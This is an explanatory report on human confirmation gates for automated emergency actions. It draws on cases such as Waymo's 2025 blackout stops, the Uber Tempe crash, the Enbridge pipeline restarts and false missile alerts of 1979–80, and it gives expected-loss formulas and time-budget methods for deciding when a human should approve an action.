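# Human confirmation of automated halts and emergency actions

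## What a human confirmation gate is

A human confirmation gate is a point at which an automated system must wait for a person, called the confirmer, to approve an action before the system takes it. Militaries use gates for interceptor launches, emergency agencies for public warnings, and trading firms for unusually large orders. Developers now also use them for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with tools, such as running commands on a computer. Some gates apply to routine actions and others to emergency actions, which limit harm already under way or expected soon. In an emergency, a wait of a few seconds can decide the outcome.

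### One halt, from detector to action

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The detector in this case is the car's own software, which recognises that a signal is out and treats the junction as a four-way stop. The car usually then drives on by itself, but Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the car sometimes stops and asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed. The employee is the confirmer, and crossing the junction is the action. A system's default on silence is what it does when the confirmer doesn't answer in time. Waymo's default was to keep the car waiting where it was.

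This worked for several hours. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but Waymo noticed no particular trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests from its cars rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. In a blackout, many cars send requests at once, so a team large enough for scattered requests falls behind. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a later city hearing, reported about 70 remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

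Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo had 829 cars in the blackout area, which made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and the filing does not separate them from those caused by unanswered requests. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove off on its own. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. By that measure the system mostly worked, but the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires. According to a city official and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes.

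Waymo set up the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, when its operation was much smaller. It has since started notifying its cars of regional power outages so that they send fewer requests, and it has added an internal alert for surges in requests.

### Five ways to divide an action

A gate is one of several ways to share an action between a system and a person. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, contains the ten-level scale usually used to describe them. The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. For this report, five arrangements cover the scale, listed here in order of increasing human involvement.

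| Arrangement | If the person stays silent | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts alone | It acts | 8 to 10 | A lift's brake grips when the cable fails |
| The system acts and a person reviews afterwards | It has already acted | 7 | A bank's software blocks a card and notifies the fraud team |
| The system acts unless vetoed | It acts once the time for a veto runs out | 6 | A computer announces a restart and offers a cancel button |
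| The system acts only if approved | It does not act | 5 | A Waymo car waits for a remote employee |
| A person starts the action | Nothing happens | 1 to 4 | A train driver brakes after a warning |

Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, with the same message and the same two buttons. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person cancels within a fixed time, called the veto window. If that window is two seconds and the person is looking elsewhere, the system in practice acts alone. Sheridan and Verplank imagined a computer that informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. When Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000, they described level 6 as giving the person a restricted time to veto.

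The larger change in the 2000 model was to split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A confirmation gate sits between the last two, so a designer can keep a person in charge of the final step while machines collect and interpret all the information before it. The confirmer then approves or refuses a conclusion with no way to check the observations behind it, a problem that a single automation rating for the whole system would hide.

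In an exchange with the human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such scales may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are best used to describe who may do what, not to predict whether the confirmer will be paying attention.

Similar scales now exist for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator starts or approves the agent's actions. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. These roles describe a whole agent, whereas a gate applies to a particular action, so an agent with an approver takes most steps alone and waits for confirmation on a few. *Defining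 AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, keeps the five roles and separates autonomy from capability (how well an agent performs on tests). A very capable agent can still have a gate before every action.

### Where the gate sits

Waiting is most dangerous before an emergency action. In Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had no confirmation gate in the strict sense, since it never asked its operator anything, but its design included the same kind of pause. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, says that the software held off braking for one second when it judged that only hard braking or an abrupt change in braking would prevent a collision. During that second,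 the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds. The pause then lasted one second, during which the car covered about 19 metres at a little over 40 miles per hour. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and for that situation Uber had specified an alert and a gentle slowdown. The car was still doing 39 miles per hour just before it hit her. The time budget is the time between detection and the last moment when acting still helps, and a gate on an emergency action uses up that time while the harm continues.

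By contrast, delaying an ordinary action that might do harm also delays the harm. Suppose an AI agent asks its user's permission to delete a folder of old files, and the user is at lunch. The user loses an hour of the agent's work, which may matter, but the files have not been deleted. How much the wait protects the user depends on whether the deletion can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which the designer decides, from whether the action can be undone, which is a property of the action itself.

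A gate can also require human confirmation before a system resumes normal operation after a halt. Waymo's cars had this kind of gate, since they had already stopped. A late answer prolongs the halt, which is usually safer than resuming, but not always, such as when a car is stopped in front of an ambulance. The greater danger is that the person wrongly approves the restart.

Wrongly approving a restart after a correct automatic halt can make an accident much worse, as happened with an oil pipeline in Marshall, Michigan. The line, owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, ruptured at about 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, and the local pump station shut itself down within minutes (Michigan Public, 2012). According to Canada's National Energy Board, control room staff blamed the alarms on column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipe that can produce similar readings. They restarted the line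 at 4 a.m. and again at 7:10 a.m. Those two start-ups accounted for 81% of the oil released, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). A manager had given permission for a third (The Tyee, 2012) when an outside caller told the control room what had happened, more than 17 hours after the rupture.

### Silence and error

Every gate has a default for when the human doesn't respond, whether or not anyone chose it. Waymo's cars waited indefinitely, while Uber's software resumed control after one second. In the pipeline case, the default was a company rule. After a rupture in 1991 spilled 1.7 million gallons in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, Enbridge required its operators to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve an unexplained abnormal reading within ten minutes. This default is sensible because it requires a shutdown when operators are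 in doubt, but no machine enforced it. In 2010, as The Tyee noted, the operators didn't follow the rule and pumped oil for over an hour.

The right default depends on whether false alarms or missed emergencies are worse. A false alarm is a signal to act when there is no emergency, and a missed emergency is one that doesn't get the action it needs. A more sensitive detector generally misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms. A confirmer can make a sensitive detector tolerable by rejecting false alarms, but can also reject true ones or answer them too late. For example, if a detector catches 95 of 100 emergencies and the confirmer approves 90% of those in time, the system acts on about 86. The next section covers how to weigh that loss against the false alarms avoided.

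A person can't confirm a halt if the request never reaches them, and a bad measurement can mislead a person as easily as a machine. Before a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, a trackside detector at Salem measured one of its wheel bearings at 103°F above the air temperature. The bearing was already on fire and should have read much hotter. The detector therefore sent a non-critical alarm to an analyst in a back office, and the crew heard nothing, as an investigator explained in Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024). Nineteen miles later, another detector measured 253°F above the air temperature and radioed the crew directly, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024). In this system, the temperature reading determined whether an alarm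 went to an analyst or directly to the crew.

### The case for gates and the case against

The main argument for a gate is that a person may have information that the detector cannot get. Enbridge's control room learned of its rupture from a caller. In Tempe, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not determine that she was crossing. A person watching the road had a fair chance of seeing that she was, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

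A gate also makes someone answerable for the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, which deals with regulated settings, treats a system's level of autonomy as determining, among other things, accountability for decisions. A named person who approved an action can explain it, and an organisation can train or replace that person. This argument is weaker if the confirmer had no real chance to judge the action.

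Confirmation gates add delay, which matters most for emergency actions, and they rely on sustained watching, which suits human attention poorly. The operator in Tempe was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when supervising a machine that usually works. Researchers had described the problem decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may worsen the problems with its human operator, because designers leave that person responsible for abnormal conditions. *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, described jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", in which critical moments are rare and unpredictable.

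This can easily become responsibility without real control. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. The finding that she would have had time to react if she had been watching suggests that she had some real control. But an operator who relied on the car to warn her would have heard its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to do much. With AI agents, the number of requests is more of a problem than the time available to answer them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for agents that ask permission, since people who approve the same prompt many times tend to stop reading it.

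## Deciding whether to add a gate: error costs and time

A gate on an emergency action stops some false alarms from doing damage, but it also blocks or delays some correct responses. Whether the gate is worth having depends on how often each happens and how much harm it prevents or causes.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a method for deciding whether a person or an automated system should detect a failure. The method compares the expected value of each option, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It requires the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The same reasoning applies to a gate, except that the machine and the person act one after the other.

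### Gates on emergency actions

For a single alarm, let p be the probability that it is true. M is the loss if a true alarm gets no response. D is the extra loss if the response comes late because the system waited for an answer, and F is the loss from acting on a false alarm.

| What happens | Loss if the alarm is true | Loss if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts alone | 0 | F |
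| The confirmer approves in time | D | F |
| The confirmer refuses or answers too late | M | 0 |

Let h be the share of true alarms that the confirmer approves in time, and f the share of false alarms they approve. A slow confirmer has a low h, even if their judgement is good.

A system that acts alone loses F on every false alarm, so its average loss per alarm is (1 − p)F. With a gate, the loss from false alarms falls to (1 − p)fF, because the confirmer rejects the rest. True alarms now have a cost too. The confirmer fails to approve a share 1 − h of them, at a loss of M each, and approves the others after a delay that costs D. The gate helps when the first effect is larger than the second:

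**(1 − p)(1 − f)F > p[(1 − h)M + hD]**

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents and the right side is the harm that it adds.

The value of p is often much lower than a detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a detector makes 10 million checks, 100 of them during emergencies. If it catches 95% of the emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks, it produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are true, so a good confirmer can reject many false alarms.

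A confirmer who sees only the detector's output can't do much to separate true alarms from false ones, because they look nearly the same on the screen, so h is close to f. If they are equal, the test becomes (1 − h)[(1 − p)F − pM] > phD. This can hold only when (1 − p)F is greater than pM, which means that acting on these alarms does more harm on average than ignoring them. In that case the designer should switch off the automatic action rather than have someone block part of it at random. If the alarms are worth acting on, an uninformed confirmer makes the system worse. The confirmer will probably approve almost everything, so h and f will both be near 1 and the gate will mainly add delay. To do better, the confirmer needs independent evidence, such as the outside call in the Enbridge case.

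### A market halt and a weapon launch

Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary. In the first, a system halts trading when prices fall abnormally fast, and half of its alarms are true (p = 0.5). An unnecessary halt costs 1 unit, missing a necessary halt costs 20, and delaying one costs 2. The confirmer approves 80% of true alarms and 40% of false ones. Per alarm, the gate prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 units of loss and adds 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2) = 2.8 units, about nine times as much as it prevents.

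Even a perfect confirmer wouldn't make this gate worthwhile. Approving every true alarm and rejecting every false one would prevent 0.5 units of loss per alarm, but the wait would add 1 unit. With the original confirmer, the gate helps only if fewer than about 10% of alarms are true.

In the second case, a system launches a weapon when it detects an attack. One alarm in a thousand is true (p = 0.001). A mistaken launch does 1,000 units of harm, failing to respond to a real attack does 100, and delay does none. The confirmer approves half of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. On average, the gate prevents 0.999 × 0.9 × 1,000, or about 899 units of harm per alarm, and adds 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.05, so it greatly reduces harm even though the confirmer rejects half of the true alarms.

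The inequality compares a gate with a system that acts alone. A designer can also choose to take no action on the alarm, and that option changes how to interpret the second result.

| Average loss per alarm | System acts alone | System acts only if approved | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market halt | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Weapon launch | 999 | about 100 | 0.1 |

The gate on the weapon removes nine-tenths of the loss, but the remaining tenth is a thousand times the loss from never launching on this alarm. Launching with approval would be better than never launching only if the confirmer approved fewer than about one false alarm in 20,000. On these numbers, there is a case for a gate over automatic launch, but a much stronger case for a better detector or no launch.

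Both examples assume that the system does nothing if the confirmer stays silent. A veto window raises both h and f. Suppose that in the market case h rises to 0.98 and f to 0.6, while a short window cuts the cost of delay from 2 to 0.2. The gate then prevents 0.2 units of loss and adds about 0.3. It still does slightly more harm than good, but the veto window removes most of the net harm.

### Gates on ordinary actions

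For an ordinary action, the confirmer's job is to catch the rare request that would do harm. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, L the loss from each one that goes ahead, and c the share of harmful requests that the confirmer refuses. The gate then saves qcL per request on average. Each prompt costs k in interruption and lost time. The confirmer also wrongly refuses a share r of the harmless requests and loses the benefit B of each, so the gate pays when:

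**qcL > k + (1 − q)rB**

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, one of which would cause $5,000 of damage (q = 0.001 and L = 5,000). Each prompt takes about 15 seconds of a $60-an-hour user's time, which costs 25 cents. The user also wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests, each worth $10. The prompts cost $250 and the wrong refusals about $300, for a total of $550. If the user catches 15% of harmful requests, the gate prevents $750 of damage on average, which is more than it costs. At 5% it prevents only $250, so it loses money. The gate breaks even at a catch rate of about 11%.

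This is a low threshold, and meeting it doesn't make the agent safe. A user who catches 15% of harmful requests still approves the other 85%, and damage still averages $4,250 per 1,000 requests.

Showing fewer confirmation prompts can help more than improving the prompts themselves. If software could identify the riskiest tenth of requests and prompt only for those, and that tenth contained all the harmful ones, q would rise to 0.01 and the break-even catch rate would fall to about 1%. Fewer prompts may also make users more attentive, which would raise c. Developers should measure c rather than assume it, because it depends on how people respond to a particular prompt.

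Under the two inequalities, an emergency gate that nobody answers results in a loss of M for every true alarm, while an unanswered gate on ordinary actions loses only the benefit B of each harmless request. A confirmer who instantly approves everything does little damage at an emergency gate but gives no protection at an ordinary one.

### Building a time budget

A designer can't estimate h or D without knowing how long people take. The process has five stages: the system detects the emergency and notifies the confirmer, the confirmer understands the situation and decides, and a person or machine acts. Slow detection leaves less time for the other stages. In Tempe, Uber's software recognised the emergency so late that any confirmer would have had almost no time to answer.

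Suppose a chemical tank will overflow 20 minutes after a high-level alarm. An operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to check it against other gauges, one to decide, and six to reach a valve and close it. That totals 12 minutes, leaving eight to spare. Whether eight is enough depends on what could go wrong, such as a stiff valve or a second alarm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) addresses this problem for operators who must work equipment by hand during a fire. It defines the available time as the time from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. Diagnosis time covers working out that the action is necessary and deciding to take it, while implementation time covers fetching tools, travelling, doing the work and checking the result. An action is feasible if a crew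 can complete it in the available time, which one success in three attempts is enough to show. It is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions.

In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much extra time a reliable action needs. One of their exercises concerned a hypothetical fire that threatened a reactor's component cooling system. Sorted into the five stages, the crew's 24 minutes look like this:

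| Stage | Work | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect and locate the fire | 5 |
| Notify | Bring two operators to the control room and give them instructions | 3 |
| Understand and decide | Follow a procedure that already specifies the steps | Almost none |
| Act | Travel, switch cooling trains, pull breakers, close a valve and confirm | 16 |

The plant had decided in advance what to do in a fire, so the fire alone was enough to trigger the procedure. At a confirmation gate, by contrast, a person usually spends most of the time understanding the alarm, and acting may take one click. Writing a rule in advance for what to approve can therefore save more time than a faster button.

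The experts then added time for things a drill can't reproduce, such as water on the floor, poor radio contact and differences between crews. This multiplied the original 24 minutes by 1.25 to about 2. In a harder exercise, where three valves had already closed by themselves, the additions raised the response time from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60. The panel settled on a margin of at least 2, meaning the available time should be at least double the time measured in a drill. By that standard the tank operator needs 24 minutes and has only 20.

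The factor of 2 is expert judgement, not a measurement. The panel produced it for a proposed rule that the NRC later dropped, and the NRC warned analysts against treating it as a fixed requirement. It is still a useful check on a design time based on one well-rested person in a quiet room.

### From response times to error rates

Slow answers lower h, and an average response time doesn't show how common they are. Suppose confirmers' response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 30 seconds and a moderate spread (a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale). Then 88% of them answer within a minute and 99% within two minutes. If they also judge 90% of true alarms correctly regardless of response time, h is 0.45 for a 30-second budget, so a design based on the median response would miss more than half of the emergencies. With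 a budget of one minute, h rises to 0.79, and with two minutes it rises to 0.89.

Nuclear engineers have long used curves of this general kind. The best-known early source is the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). In THERP, the probability that the control room crew still hasn't diagnosed the problem falls steeply in the minutes after an alarm. The handbook's error probabilities are estimates for trained nuclear crews, with separate estimates for mistakes in carrying out the response.

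Later methods also separated diagnosis from action but drew their numbers from different sources. One NRC procedure based its diagnosis curves on simulator runs of serious accident scenarios. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes another method, HCR/ORE, which compares the crew's median response time, the delay before the cue and the time needed to operate the equipment with the total time before an undesired outcome. SPAR-H, for which the NRC has published step-by-step guidance, adjusts a base error rate for conditions such as stress and available time.

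IDHEAS, a more recent NRC method, maps the crew's tasks in a diagram and models the uncertainty in their timing. Its error probabilities still come from a panel of experts, and it assumes a control room crew that has trained together for plant disturbances. A lone employee who approves requests from an AI agent, or a trader who sees one unusual prompt a year, may be much less reliable, so the shape of these curves is more useful to other designers than their values.

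### How far safety rules rely on operators

A regulator can rule out relying on people early in an accident instead of estimating an error rate for each action. Germany's 30-minute rule requires a nuclear plant's automatic protection to control an accident for the first half hour without depending on the operators, although they may still act during that time. Some licensing analyses elsewhere use the same 30-minute assumption for every event, which may be too cautious for the milder ones.

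The American standard, ANS-58.8 from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), is more detailed. An earlier edition gave criteria for deciding whether an operator could start a safety function or the plant had to start it automatically. It also set minimum time intervals that the plant's design had to provide before a safety analysis could count on an operator's action. ANS cautioned that these intervals did not predict how long operators would take. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits for such actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

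The NRC once considered requiring plants to automate more of these actions. In a 1982 estimate, the NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The change would have cost the industry and the regulator an estimated $72 million in total. The NRC closed the issue without adding requirements because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators and symptom-based emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Symptom-based procedures tell a crew how to respond to instrument readings before they have identified the cause, which shortens the understanding stage.

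Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects chemical plants and other hazardous sites, treats an operator who must respond to an alarm as part of the safety system. According to HSE's *Control systems*, analysts typically assume that the operator will fail to respond correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in 100, but no lower.

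These failure rates limit how much protection a company can claim. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in 10 years, an operator who fails one time in ten reduces that to once in 100 years. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company claim that an alarm and its operator, as a low-integrity function, reduce risk by up to a factor of 10. To claim more, the company must treat the alarm, the equipment and the operator together as a safety instrumented system under BS EN 61511. The industry guidance that HSE cites requires safety-related alarms to be independent of the process control system, have a simple written response and stay on display while active. The company must also state and verify the workload and performance it expects of the operator.

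These operators start a response themselves rather than confirm a machine's choice, so their failure rates are only a rough guide to h. Still, the rates suggest that a designer should have evidence for assuming an h above 0.9, and that 0.99 is about the highest value to expect. Even at 0.99, the gate on the market halt adds 1.09 units of loss per alarm and prevents only 0.3, because it still delays the halt.

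### Warning a pilot or pulling up automatically

In a fast jet, the time budget can be too short for any confirmation. A pilot who blacks out in a hard turn or becomes disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A warning helps only if the pilot hears it, grasps the danger, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out in time, so h is zero for an unconscious pilot.

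The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16s in 2014, pulls the aircraft up by itself. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit display footage of one recovery, reported as the fourth confirmed save. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything for the pull-up to happen but can override it.

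The count of saves has grown. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* raised this to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's manufacturer page, *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory, one of the system's developers, also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. Confirming that figure would require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent as well as the saves.

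Unwanted activations are much less well documented. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, but none of these accounts gives the number of unnecessary pull-ups. Without that number, nobody can calculate p from the published record or say how often the system has interfered with a pilot who was in control. The case for automatic action here rests mostly on the other terms. M is the loss of an aircraft and its pilot, and an incapacitated pilot can't approve a pull-up.

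The requirement also times the wait sensibly. A system that acts only when it must leaves the pilot in control until the last moment when recovery is still possible, then pulls up. By contrast, Uber's one-second pause began only after the software had recognised the emergency.

### Unknown probabilities and unpriced losses

The hardest number to estimate is usually p. Emergencies are rare, so a detector may produce hundreds of false alarms before its first true one. If 300 independent alarms have all been false, p could still be anywhere from zero to about 1% at the 95% confidence level. For warnings of nuclear attack, where every alarm so far has been false, no amount of history gives a precise value. An attacker can also change p by deliberately triggering false alarms.

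A designer can often manage without a precise value of p by calculating the break-even point. In the market example it is about 10%, so if p plausibly lies between 30% and 70%, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the range is 5% to 20%, the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the designer would do better to collect more data or reduce the losses from delay. Even specialists' estimates can be very uncertain. The NRC warned that a more specific analysis could raise or lower its score for automating operator actions by a factor of 10 to 100.

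The confirmer's accuracy also varies. People who see many false alarms may start to reject true ones, which lowers h. In a large emergency, requests also arrive together, as those from Waymo's cars did when traffic signals went out, so h can fall sharply when M is highest. An average h measured on quiet days will then overstate the gate's value.

Some losses have no agreed value. The inequality depends only on the ratios between losses, but how bad a mistaken launch is compared with an unanswered attack is still a moral and political judgement. A false alarm may also harm different people from those the action protects, and averaging the losses hides this. The inequality also leaves out the value of having a named person who must answer for the decision.

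Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. One alternative is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the market example, this still favours an automatic halt, whose worst result is a loss of 1 unit, compared with 20 for a gate. In the weapon example, it rules out both automatic launch and launch with approval, because either can end in a mistaken launch, with a loss of 1,000 units. The loss from never launching on the alarm is at most 100.

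## Giving the confirmer independent evidence: missile warning and air defence

Missile warning is the clearest attempt to give a confirmer independent evidence. Its designers gave duty officers two kinds of sensor to compare and, for some attacks, enough time to do so. Air defence crews need the same kind of evidence but may have less than a minute to check it.

### From satellite to president

In 1980, American satellites detected missile launches by the heat of the rocket's exhaust, and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. Something that only resembles a rocket plume to a satellite is unlikely to produce a matching radar track. Engineers call this arrangement dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater (1980) called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate's Armed Services Committee.

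The data went to four command posts. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, did the main analysis. The others were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup for that centre. The satellites and a newer type of coastal radar also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack with data straight from the sensors.

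When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the duty officers held a conference call. In a missile display conference they examined the data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect bombers and command aircraft. A missile attack conference added the president. Hart and Goldwater gave these counts for 18 months:

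| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The 147 calls about possible threats averaged roughly two a week. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. But *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that afternoon, puts the incident below the level of a threat assessment conference.

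A land-based Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15. Waiting for radar to confirm the satellite warning therefore took 10 to 15 minutes, around half the available time. Missiles from submarines near the coast left far less time, and one radar network of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

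Officers use agreement between sensors to judge a warning, but the weapons can be launched without it. The Arms Control Association notes that the American and Russian presidents both keep the option of retaliating before they have confirmed a nuclear strike.

### Why the sensors must fail separately

Suppose a satellite and a radar each catch 95% of attacks and each raise a false alarm on 1% of quiet checks. If their errors are independent, requiring both to signal an attack cuts false alarms a hundredfold, to 0.01% of quiet checks (1% of 1%), and still catches about 90% of attacks. However, confirmation has to wait for the slower sensor.

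Now suppose both sensors report through one computer, which falsely reports an attack on 0.1% of checks. The false alarm rate rises elevenfold, to about 0.11%, and better sensors can't bring it below 0.1%. The confirmer therefore needs to see sensor data that hasn't passed through the shared computer.

At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) recounts that one of three West Coast radars had reported with "high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Procedure technically required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, but the officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.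 Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Agreement between sensors can't settle every case. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands during troop training. Nobody doubted the launch, but officers didn't yet know where the missiles would land, and the possible landing points of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once they knew.

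### November 1979: simulated missiles on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. The U.S. Space Force traces the data to a planned software test that simulated a world war on an offline backup system. The simulation reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and detected none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions in less than a minute. According to Brown, the threat assessment conference judged the attack false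 within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes missile crews receiving preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarding their aircraft.

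Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. NORAD then moved software testing to a separate site. GAO put the cost at $16 million.

### June 1980: one chip behind every display

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device replaced some of the zeros with twos. The chip handled the messages after NORAD had analysed its sensor data, so the satellites and radars could not prevent the error. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and looked normal.

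The first incident, on May 28, lasted six seconds. The second began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, when SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the rest of the sequence:

| Time after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
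| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles, followed shortly by 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the direct sensor data showed nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that an attack would produce, and different posts had different pictures. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) put the time at two to three minutes. Closing the incident took ten times as long, partly because the Pentagon's duty officer tried to end it by calling the threat assessment conference. The conference set off standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off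 after everyone had concluded that the data were wrong.

SAC's quick response was deliberate. Its bombers waited on the ground, where a submarine-launched missile could destroy them within minutes, so crews started their engines on any warning, however doubtful. This is a sensible use of the comparison of harms for emergency gates, since an unnecessary engine start does little harm and the crew can undo it. A retaliatory strike needed many further human decisions.

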